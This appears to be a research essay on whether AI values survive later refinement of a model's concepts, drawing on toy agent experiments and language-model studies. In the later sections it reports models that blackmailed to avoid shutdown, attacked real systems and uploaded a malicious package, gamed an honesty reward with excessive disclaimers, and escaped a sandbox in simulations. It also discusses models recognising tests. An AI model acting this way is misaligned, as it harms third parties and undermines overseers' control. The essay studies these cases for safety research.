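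Researchers have tested what a model keeps when its training in a language stops early. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models learned one language, then switched abruptly to another and never heard the first again. Early exposure could leave hidden structure that helped with later learning, even when no measurable skill remained. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) found that models exposed longer to a first language tended to lose more accuracy in it when they went on to a second. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that some models forget the first kind of data they trained on if the later data contains nothing that helps preserve it. These findings concern skills, not values, but they suggest that an experimenter should try several lengths of early training and look for traces that don't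 show up in behaviour.

Minder and colleagues have published their data, their code and copies of their models saved during pretraining, which makes the missing group fairly easy to add. The experimenter takes the model that gets reflections throughout pretraining, at about a tenth of the way through, and continues training it on the same documents in the same order without the reflections. This early slice contains about 5 million of the 51.4 million reflections. Fitting them all into it would require a reflection for nearly every one of its roughly 50 million documents, so it is simpler to keep the original density and compare the early slice with an equally large one at the end.

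The experiment then has five groups: no reflections, reflections throughout, the early slice, the late slice, and an early slice of neutral first-person comments. The last group tests whether the marker and the new voice have an effect by themselves. The first two groups already exist. At the larger scale, where the effect on dilemmas appeared, a full run takes about 6,300 GPU-hours. The early slice needs nine tenths of a run, the late slice one tenth, and the neutral comments a full run, for a total of about 12,600 GPU-hours per seed.

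The main difficulty is establishing that the model had the value when the slice ended, since its choices might not show it. The experimenter can copy the model at that point and train the copy on the matching conversations, leaving out every one that cites the article against manipulation. If the copy still prefers honest persuasion, and does so more than a copy of the untreated model trained on the same conversations, the model had the value. She then repeats the test with the finished model. Unless she leaves out the conversations that cite the article both times, post-training will teach the value again and hide any loss.

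The experimenter also has to confirm that the model split a relevant concept after the slice ended, since a model that has read 50 billion tokens may already distinguish evidence from pressure. Before fixing the slice, she tests earlier copies of the model on this distinction to find a point where they still do no better than guessing. The slice may have to end after 1% of pretraining. The final test uses cases that the model couldn't tell apart at the end of the slice but can by the end of pretraining, along with some that it could tell apart all along.

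| Final behaviour of the early-slice version | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Matches the throughout version on old and new distinctions | The value survived refinement without further teaching |
| Right on the old distinctions, no better than the untreated model on the new ones | The value stayed attached to the crude concept |
| Matches the untreated model everywhere | The value disappeared, and the later reflections did the work in the throughout version |
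| Matches the untreated model, but relearns the value from fewer examples | A trace remained that no longer guides choices |

The late slice helps interpret the third row. Ji and colleagues' theorem doesn't account for the order of training, so it predicts that equal slices at the start and the end leave the same amount of the value. If the late slice leaves much more, then order matters, and the early value was either overwritten or lost its object. The neutral comments and the untreated model can't separate these two causes because both go through the same pretraining. Separating them would require a matched control, which is hardly possible in pretraining because ordinary web text refines nearly every concept.

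Ordinary web text also contains many opinions about honesty and manipulation, which may teach the value again after the reflections stop. The untreated model is trained on the same opinions, so subtracting its score removes their direct effect. But a model trained on the reflections may learn more from those opinions, in which case the early slice would have worked by changing what the model learned later. To rule this out, the experimenter could install an arbitrary value that web text rarely supports or opposes, such as the preference for Latin over botany that researchers gave to Kimi K2.6. She would learn less about honesty, but if the preference survived, the later text is unlikely to have caused it.

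## Measuring what was kept and reading the result

In all of these experiments, researchers infer an agent's values from its responses to a test, but further training can change those responses without changing what the agent wants. Minder and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their finished models on chemistry.

### Models that stopped answering with a letter

Each of their constitution questions offers four actions, labelled A to D. The researchers compared how probable each letter was as the model's next word and took the most probable one as its choice, rather than having the model write out an answer. After the chemistry training, the models were unlikely to reply with a letter. On a sample of 60 questions, the combined probability of the four letters fell from 0.599 to 0.135 in the version with reflections throughout pretraining, and from 0.857 to 0.123 in the version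 with none. The most probable next words were now the openings of ordinary sentences.

The researchers therefore changed the scoring. They asked in plain words which option was best, then compared the probability of each letter after the phrase "The best course of action is option". The throughout version had scored 66.7% before the chemistry training, and afterward it scored 40.1% by the old method. Six other phrases that lead up to a letter raised its score to between 55.3% and 56.6%, so the gain does not depend on the exact wording. The old method would have shown a loss of about 27 points, at least 15 of which came from the format of the answer.

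Even the remaining 11 points are uncertain, because the score from before the chemistry training comes from the old method. A matched control would not fully remove the problem, since two models can lose the habit of answering with a letter to different degrees, as these two did. Scoring every model by both methods, before and after the further training, is safer.

The models also had a strong position bias. When they had to answer with a letter, they picked the first one about 95% of the time, whatever it stood for. To correct for this, the researchers asked each question four times, so that every action appeared once in each position, and added up each action's log-probabilities (the logarithms of its probabilities). As an invented example with only two actions, suppose the first position adds 3 to an action's score and the model's preference for honesty adds 0.5.

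| Order | Honest action | Dishonest action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest action first | 3.5 | 0 |
| Dishonest action first | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

The model picks the first action both times, but the totals show a preference for honesty. A marsh agent that always turns left should be tested the same way, with the bird on the left in half the trials.

A test that uses only one format can hide how much a value depends on that format. When Minder and colleagues replaced the chat format with a plain list of questions and answers, their models complied with harmful requests much more often, but their answers to the constitution questions barely changed.

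### Choices the agent is forced to make

An agent that can tell birds from decoys but picks the bird about half the time probably doesn't care which it guards. But when a test offers no way to express indifference, an agent that doesn't care can appear to have a preference.

Language models often express no preference between two options when a test allows it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two values they favoured, and the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to rank human lives by nationality when it had to answer on a four-point scale. When offered a neutral option, it valued all the lives equally.

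*Utility Engineering* (2025) defends forced choices, arguing that a model that always picks A is expressing indifference and that averaging over both orders correctly turns its answers into a 50–50 split. In one example, GPT-4o picked whichever came first, a car or a competing offer, but consistently chose the car when the researchers made the offer smaller. This is a sensible test, but a position habit doesn't always mean indifference. Minder and colleagues' models picked the first letter nearly every time, yet still showed preferences once the researchers cancelled out the habit.

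The experimenter can make the bird the worse option by placing the decoy closer to the agent, then increase the difference in distance until the agent switches to the decoy. An indifferent agent will switch as soon as the decoy is slightly closer, so the extra distance an agent will walk to reach a bird measures the strength of its preference. The experimenter has to run these trials in water where the agent has shown it can find its way.

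### Orderly choices that are still wrong

If a single value guides the agent, its choices across many pairs should fit together. Brown and Young tested this with their scores for objects, which require the odds of different choices to multiply. For example, suppose (with invented figures) that the marsh agent chooses a bird over a charging post in 80% of trials, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a post over a decoy in 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. The odds that it chooses a bird over a decoy should then be

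4/1 × 7/3 = 28/3, or about 90%.

If it chooses the bird in only 60% of those trials, no single ranking describes its choices. Perhaps it goes by warmth in one kind of trial and by shape in another, as we would expect if the refinement had split the value into parts.

But orderly choices can also be wrong, as when a marsh agent guards a decoy every night. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o the same questions five times each, at a setting that allows little randomness. They compared how often a model repeated its most common answer with how often that answer was correct. On mathematics, the two figures stayed close. When the task was to predict the emoji in a short social media post, consistency exceeded accuracy by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. These gaps probably exaggerate the problem, because an emoji can't be wrong in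 the way a sum can.

Consistency also doesn't show where a preference came from. In Brown and Young's mazes, the cross shape attracted agents most and the colour black least after the same amount of training. Warmth might similarly attract any agent with a heat camera, which is another reason to test the agents that had no value training.

### How fast a lost value comes back

If a lost value has left a trace, the agent should relearn it faster, as the speech models in *Lost but not erased* did with their first language. In one example, the models learned German and then trained only on French. Within 4,000 training steps, their accuracy at predicting German text fell to 25.9%. It was 25.4% with scrambled audio, so the models were in effect no longer using the sound. The researchers later trained them on German again and counted the steps they needed to reach 70% accuracy.

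These models needed 14.3% fewer steps than models that had trained only on French, and 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English before French. The second comparison matters more because it rules out the possibility that learning any earlier language makes the next one easier.

The marsh experimenter could switch the reward back on and count how many nights an agent takes to protect birds again. She would compare it with an agent that never had value training, and with one that first learned to protect something else, such as frogs. A weakness of this design is that the agent may relearn quickly because it kept a skill, such as heading off foxes, rather than a liking for birds. In the speech models, the trace was mainly in the earliest layers, which process sound before the network has identified any speech sounds. Swapping those layers with the ones from a model trained only on French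 shrank the advantage more than swapping later layers did. The models had kept their early sound processing but lost most of what they had learned on top of it. To separate skill from value in the marsh, the experimenter can reward some of the agents for guarding decoys instead. If they learn this as quickly as the others relearn to guard birds, the agents kept the skill rather than the value.

The material used for relearning also matters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on risky financial advice until it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore its good behaviour, which then withstood the second round of risky advice, as if a lasting good disposition had survived the first. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the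 researchers matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

### Looking for the value inside the network

Probes avoid the problems of behaviour by looking for a value in the network's internal activity. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used one to follow four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through the training of OLMo-3, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They took 17 copies saved during pretraining and did the following with each:

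1. They had the model continue texts about a character who has the trait, and texts about a character who has the opposite one.
2. A second language model discarded any continuation that was incoherent or did not show the intended character.
3. They averaged the network's activity over each set of continuations and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the network's activity that stands for the trait.
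4. They added this direction to the activity while the model answered neutral questions, and checked whether the trait appeared in the answers.

Usable directions existed after only 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest ones were more than 70 degrees away from the final ones (a cosine of about 0.3), yet adding an early direction to the finished assistant's activity still brought out the trait. The trait's content also changed; for example, sadism made up a growing share of the evil characters' behaviour early in pretraining. This is the best evidence so far that a network's representation of a trait can go through a very large refinement and remain recognisable.

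An internal signal for a concept is evidence about an agent's concepts more than about its values. A model needs a concept of evil to write a convincing villain, and the finished assistant could still represent evil even after its developers trained it to behave well. Similarly, a marsh agent might keep a clear internal signal for "protect the bird" and never act on it. The experimenter should therefore also strengthen or suppress the signal and see whether the agent's choices change.

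Refinement can also make a probe's readings misleading. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a lightweight method that extracts directions from a model before further training, then uses 115 neutral prompts to measure the activity of every later copy along them. If training turns the model's direction for a trait so that its cosine with the old one is 0.3, a trait at full strength will register at 30% of its strength. The experimenter would then report that a value had faded when only its representation had moved. Ordinary fine-tuning probably turns the directions much less than pretraining does, but a training stage designed to change an agent's concepts might turn them a lot. It is better to extract the direction again after each refinement and report measurements along both the old and new directions.

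It's also unclear how closely internal signals follow behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when researchers realigned a misaligned model by training it on correct code, the internal features most responsible for the misalignment became less active. But Rao and colleagues found that an abrupt internal change, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour. Liu and colleagues used an internal measure to predict how training on one value shifts others. It reached a correlation of 0.45, and the highest possible for a measure of that kind was 0.89.

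The speech models show why it helps to use more than one measure. After the models had switched to French, a comparison of their internal activity found a trace of German of 8.3% on the researchers' scale. The trace was 6.3% in the models that had learned English first, and the two uncertainty ranges overlapped. The researchers needed the relearning test to distinguish a memory of German from general familiarity with related languages, because the comparison of internal activity could not separate them.

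### What each result would mean

The table lists the possible results when the experimenter offers the refined agents a bird and a decoy. An agent that guards both has kept its value according to its own translation but not according to its designer's intention, so she judges each result by the standard she wrote down beforehand.

| Result | Hypothesis it favours | Best alternative explanation | How to check |
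|---|---|---|---|
| The value follows the intended half: the agent guards birds and drops decoys | Robust | Live birds attract any agent with a sharper sensor | Test agents that had no value training |
| It follows a proxy, such as dark things that sit low in the water | Brittle | The feature stands out and would attract any agent | Test the untrained agents, and swap the feature between birds and decoys |
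| It covers both halves equally | Neither: the value stayed with the old, coarse concept | The agent cannot recognise the difference, or cannot use it when choosing | Test recognition, and let the action head go on learning |
| It scatters, with no stable pattern | Brittle | The agent is indifferent, or a position habit drives its choices | Swap positions, vary the distances, allow "neither" |
| It disappears together with competence | Neither: forgetting | The value is intact but the agent can no longer act on it | Restore the skill alone, then test the value again |

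*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers some support for the last check. The researchers trained language models on several kinds of data that made them misaligned. Further training in a particular skill reduced the misalignment when the data had also weakened that skill, but not when the data had improved it. If an agent has stopped guarding birds and also gets lost, an experimenter could train it to find its way, without rewarding it for guarding birds, and see whether it starts guarding them again.

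### Why one refinement is not enough

Suppose one refinement lowers the agent's score by 14 points more than the control does. From this result alone, we can't tell whether the score would keep falling steadily with each new distinction, whether the agent would have coped with any refinement below a certain size, or whether it would have coped with any other split.

A series of tests can reveal a pattern that two tests would miss. *Lost but not erased* varied how long its speech models trained on their first language before switching to another. The trace of the first language roughly doubled between 3,400 and 5,000 steps, peaked somewhere between 5,000 and 6,700, and was shrinking by 8,400. A comparison of only the two shortest lengths would have suggested that it would keep growing. The pattern held in three of the four language switches tested, and in the other the trace kept increasing.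 Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in their final training from 0% to 60%, and most of the protection against harmful requests had appeared by 5%. Tests at only 30% and 60% would have suggested that these examples did almost nothing.

In the marsh, the experimenter can refine the agent's concepts in three steps, letting it tell ducks from geese, then old charging posts from new ones, then birds from decoys. Each step has its own matched control. She also runs the series with birds and decoys first. The invented figures below show the total effect of refinement after each step, in percentage points.

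| Splits so far | If only the number of splits matters | If the place matters, birds and decoys last | If the place matters, birds and decoys first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| 2 | −10 | −2 | −13 |
| 3 | −15 | −14 | −14 |

Testing only after all three splits would show almost the same loss in every column. If the order of the splits makes no difference, the agent is reacting to the amount of refinement. If the loss always appears when birds are split from decoys, regardless of when that split comes, the result depends on where the concept divides. De Blanc's corridor was a small example of this, since the new position did not divide the right end.

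Armstrong's account of splintering gives a reason to expect such a pattern. Value training rewarded ducks and geese alike, but the split between birds and decoys separates features that had nearly always occurred together. If the losses occur only at splits like this, the robust hypothesis would be right about most refinements and the brittle one about a few, and it would be useful to know how to recognise those few in advance.

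### From a result to a probability

The experimenter still has to decide how much a loss should change her mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that she starts with even odds between the robust and brittle hypotheses. If values are brittle, she gives a loss larger than the control's a probability of 0.6. She doesn't treat it as certain because a brittle value may happen to follow the right feature. If values are robust, she gives such a loss a probability of 0.2, because a sharper sensor may disturb the network more than the control training does.

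In 200 imaginary experiments, values would be brittle in 100, of which 60 would show a loss, and robust in the other 100, of which 20 would show a loss. So 60 of the 80 losses come from brittle values:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If a researcher sees a loss, the probability that values are brittle rises from 50% to 75%. If she sees none, it falls to about 33%. These figures apply to agents like hers and to the split she tested, so she would have to discount them before applying them to a deployed system.

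A faulty test weakens the evidence. Suppose that in 30% of the experiments with no real loss, a change in how the agent responds to the test produces an apparent loss, as the missing letters did after the chemistry training. The probability of seeing a loss is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 if values are brittle, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 if they are robust. Seeing a loss now raises the probability of brittleness only to 62%.

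With a sound instrument, a second independent loss would raise it from 75% to 90%. With the faulty one, repeating the test would probably reproduce the fault and add very little, so the experimenter would learn more by using a different instrument for the second run.

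## Whether the results carry over to deployed AI systems

A loss in the marsh raised the probability that values are brittle from 50% to 75%, but only for agents like those the experimenter tested. A company that sells a language model wants to know whether its own system's values are brittle, and that system is far larger, learned its concepts in a different order, and went through much more training afterwards.

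### Language models learn their concepts first

A language model usually has good concepts of birds, honesty and blackmail before developers train its values. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values it wants them to have, says that Claude emerged mainly from a wealth of human experience. If value training can reuse these concepts, the marsh experiment may test a problem that Claude doesn't have.

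But a good concept doesn't guarantee that the value attaches to it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The models had surely read enough to know what blackmail is. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted largely of chats in which the model had no tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on the chat setting and on the name.

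Some distinctions will also be new to any model. The constitution says human ideas of memory and continuity may fit Claude poorly, since it can run as many copies at once. A model that learns to accept being shut down probably starts from human ideas about death or dismissal. It might later distinguish between ending one conversation, withdrawing a model from sale and deleting its weights, and its training may not have taught it which of these to accept.

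The experimenter can bring the marsh closer to this situation by fitting the sharp sensor before she trains the agent to protect birds, then giving it one further distinction, such as which birds are tame. With a language model, she can use categories it can't have met, like the invented inscriptions.

### Size

Some effects may appear only in large models or grow with model size. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the advantage of teaching values early grew with size, but in the study by Ji and colleagues, larger models lost their safety training faster at first. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the Haiku and Sonnet classes of Claude, which are smaller than Opus. Anthropic has used the same methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

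Small models are still worth testing because researchers can train many of them and look for a trend across sizes. This requires at least three sizes with the same architecture and training data. Researchers also have to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data, because Minder and colleagues' larger models differed from the smaller ones in both.

A larger model may already know the distinction that the experiment is supposed to teach. The experimenter should run the recognition test on models of every size before the refinement, and choose a distinction that none of them knows.

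### Honesty is richer than a liking for birds

The marsh agent learns its value from a number, with no explanation of why birds matter. People learn honesty through stories, arguments and exceptions, and a value learned this way may extend to new cases more sensibly. In his interview on AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of the statement that all men are created equal. Its writers did not have votes for women in mind, but he sees a fairly direct path from the statement to women's suffrage. He also said that such extensions can fail, and that it is easy to construct toy examples of both success and failure.

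Kutasov and colleagues' experiments suggest that including reasons in the training data does matter. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down an unethical shortcut, in situations much like those in their test. The rate of misaligned behaviour, averaged over three scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using an added instruction that led the model to discuss its ethics, and trained on those answers with the instruction removed. With the best instruction they tried, the rate fell to about 3%.

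In a dataset even less similar to the test, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test. The most important step in making the dataset was having a model rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

These tests put the model in new situations without giving it new concepts, so they don't show that reasons protect a value during refinement. To test that directly, an experimenter can train two copies of a language model, one on correct choices alone and the other on correct choices with reasons, until they score the same on a value, and then refine the concepts of both. The marsh agent resembles the copy trained without reasons. If the copy trained with reasons follows the finer concept much more reliably, the marsh result makes a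 well-taught value look more brittle than it is.

### Concepts that change in use

A model's picture of the world can also change without changes to its weights. The text in its prompt, notes saved from earlier sessions and its own reasoning can introduce new distinctions. Zhang and colleagues studied 106 language models and describe the values a model expresses as the joint result of its weights, prompt and written reasoning. Prompts or reasoning were enough to shift some values, but shifting others required changes to the weights.

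Anthropic investigated four recent cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. They then found evidence that some of their targets were real. This evidence split the category "target in this exercise" into simulated and real targets without changing the models' weights.

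The models responded differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. In most of the reruns, however, it carried on.
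- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic doubts that Mythos 5's statements about a simulation can be taken at face value, and thinks its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. A language model can reason its way into ignoring a distinction it is able to draw. The marsh agent can't, because its sensor reading either separates birds from decoys or doesn't.

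An experimenter can study this kind of refinement by putting the new facts in the prompt. For example, one copy of the compassionate model reads the text on the nerves of invertebrates, another reads the text on their diets, and both are then given the same choices. Because the weights don't change, forgetting can't explain a difference between the copies. The nerves text might still hint at which answer the experimenter wants, so she should also test mentioning the facts in passing in a long document about something else. She could also save the facts as notes for a later session, or vary how long the model reasons before it chooses.

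### Value training that continues alongside everything else

In the marsh, value training ends before refinement begins, but developers don't keep the two apart. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude trains first on documents about its constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, then on chat-style examples of good answers, and finally by reinforcement learning in many environments. All three steps teach values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives less detail. It says that further training after pretraining aimed to make the model's behaviour match the constitution. Other developers may train in a different order.

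This weakens the case for the marsh design, which tests whether a value survives after developers stop teaching it. If developers teach values until the end, they can correct the problems that a new concept creates. Kutasov and colleagues also report that the benefits of value training lasted through reinforcement learning. They gave the same kind of reinforcement learning to four copies of a Haiku-class model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and those three kept their advantage. But the reinforcement learning environments targeted harmlessness, so the value training never stopped.

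Reinforcement learning to improve a model's abilities can do more damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of work from a training run for its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. During a later overhaul, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating.

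To test the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, a closed computing environment, and attacked systems outside it. The same model misbehaved less before this training. Reinforcement learning can therefore introduce new tendencies that compete with an old value, even if no concept has split. But the damage isn't inevitable. Anthropic's investigation of the incidents found that biased reasoning did not increase during its reinforcement learning runs, and that adding more environments designed to teach good values reduced it.

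The marsh question still matters because continued value training covers only the cases developers think of. Kutasov and colleagues warn that environments for training abilities are growing quickly in number and variety, so developers can't assume their usual safety data will keep generalising as well as it did. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

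The experimenter can add both features of real training. After the refinement, she gives some copies of a language model reinforcement learning on tasks that have checkable answers and are unrelated to the value, such as the greatest-common-divisor task that Lu and colleagues used. Other copies continue their value training throughout, on examples that never involve the new distinction. If only the second group applies the value correctly to the new distinction, ordinary value training is preserving the value in cases that the training doesn't cover, which would be good news for developers.

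### What developers check again after further training

METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that developers typically plan evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. These evaluations measure dangerous capabilities rather than values. Anthropic has also assessed alignment during training, starting with Claude 4.

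Most published results describe finished models. The Opus 5 system card says that Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training but reports evaluations of the final one unless it states otherwise. Testing the final snapshot makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't show whether a value weakened in one stage of training and recovered in another. OpenAI says its monitoring focused especially on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Monitoring can catch harmful actions, but it doesn't repeatedly test whether a model still holds a value.

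Developers who already keep snapshots could help with fairly little effort by publishing scores on the same test from before and after each stage. These scores wouldn't isolate the effect of refinement, because every stage changes many things at once, but they would show whether the losses researchers find in small models also occur in deployed ones, and at what stage.

### A model that recognises the test

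Unlike a marsh agent, a language model may know that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also seems to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

A model that recognizes a retention test could distort the result in either direction. It might choose the answer it expects the tester to prefer, and so appear to have kept a value that it would ignore elsewhere. It might also act carelessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Each time the newer models did so, they had first stated,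 correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the figures imply for the real world.

The matched control removes some of this distortion, since both copies face the same test. But a model that has learned more may also be better at recognising tests, and subtracting the control's result would then make that look like a change in its values. To limit this, the experimenter can hide the choice inside an ordinary task. For instance, a model planning a harbour extension might have to choose a site, with the two reefs mentioned only in the survey data. The experimenter should also count how often each copy mentions a test. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so descriptions of the scenarios could not have been in the pretraining data.

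Even a well-hidden test covers only the situations its designer imagines. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as the company found in the incidents. The company says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

### From 75% to 62.5%

Suppose the experimenter puts all these doubts together and decides there is an even chance that her marsh result says nothing about deployed systems. If it says nothing, she would expect a loss with probability 0.4 whether deployed values are brittle or robust. This is the average of the 0.6 and 0.2 that she used before. The probability of seeing a loss is now:

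- if values are brittle, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5
- if values are robust, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3

Starting from even odds, the probability of brittleness after a loss is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%.

The result has lost half its weight, since it moves her 12.5 points instead of 25. If she sees no loss, the probability falls to about 42%, instead of 33%. With these figures the relationship is simple. If r is the probability that the result carries over, then

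probability of brittleness after a loss = 50% + 25% × r.

Repeating the experiment in the same marsh would hardly help. If the marsh has nothing to do with deployed systems, it may produce a loss every time or never, in which case two losses are as likely as one. A second loss would then raise the probability only from 62.5% to about 63%. She would do better to change the design so that r is larger.

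The table shows how much three changes might recover if she makes them one after another. The amounts of doubt are invented, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones.

| Design | Chance that the result carries over | Probability of brittleness after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh only | 50% | 62.5% |
| A pretrained language model, a distinction new to it, and a value taught with reasons | 70% | 67.5% |
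| The same, followed by reinforcement learning for ability | 85% | 71.3% |
| The same, at several sizes and with hidden tests | 95% | 73.8% |

The first two changes recover most of the lost weight because they address the largest differences between the marsh and a deployed system, which are the order of learning, the richness of the value and the later training. Hidden tests and extra sizes matter less in this example, but they would matter more if the experimenter found that her models' output often mentioned being tested, or that the effect changed steeply with size.

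These gains depend on a clean experiment, which is harder to run in a language model than in a marsh. Suppose she makes the first two changes but, as in the earlier example, a fault in the test produces an apparent loss in 30% of the experiments with no real loss. She would then see a loss with a probability of about 0.70 if values are brittle and 0.46 if they are robust, so seeing one would raise the probability of brittleness to only about 60%. That is slightly less than a clean experiment in the marsh would give her, so she should check the scoring on copies with no refinement before paying for the larger study.
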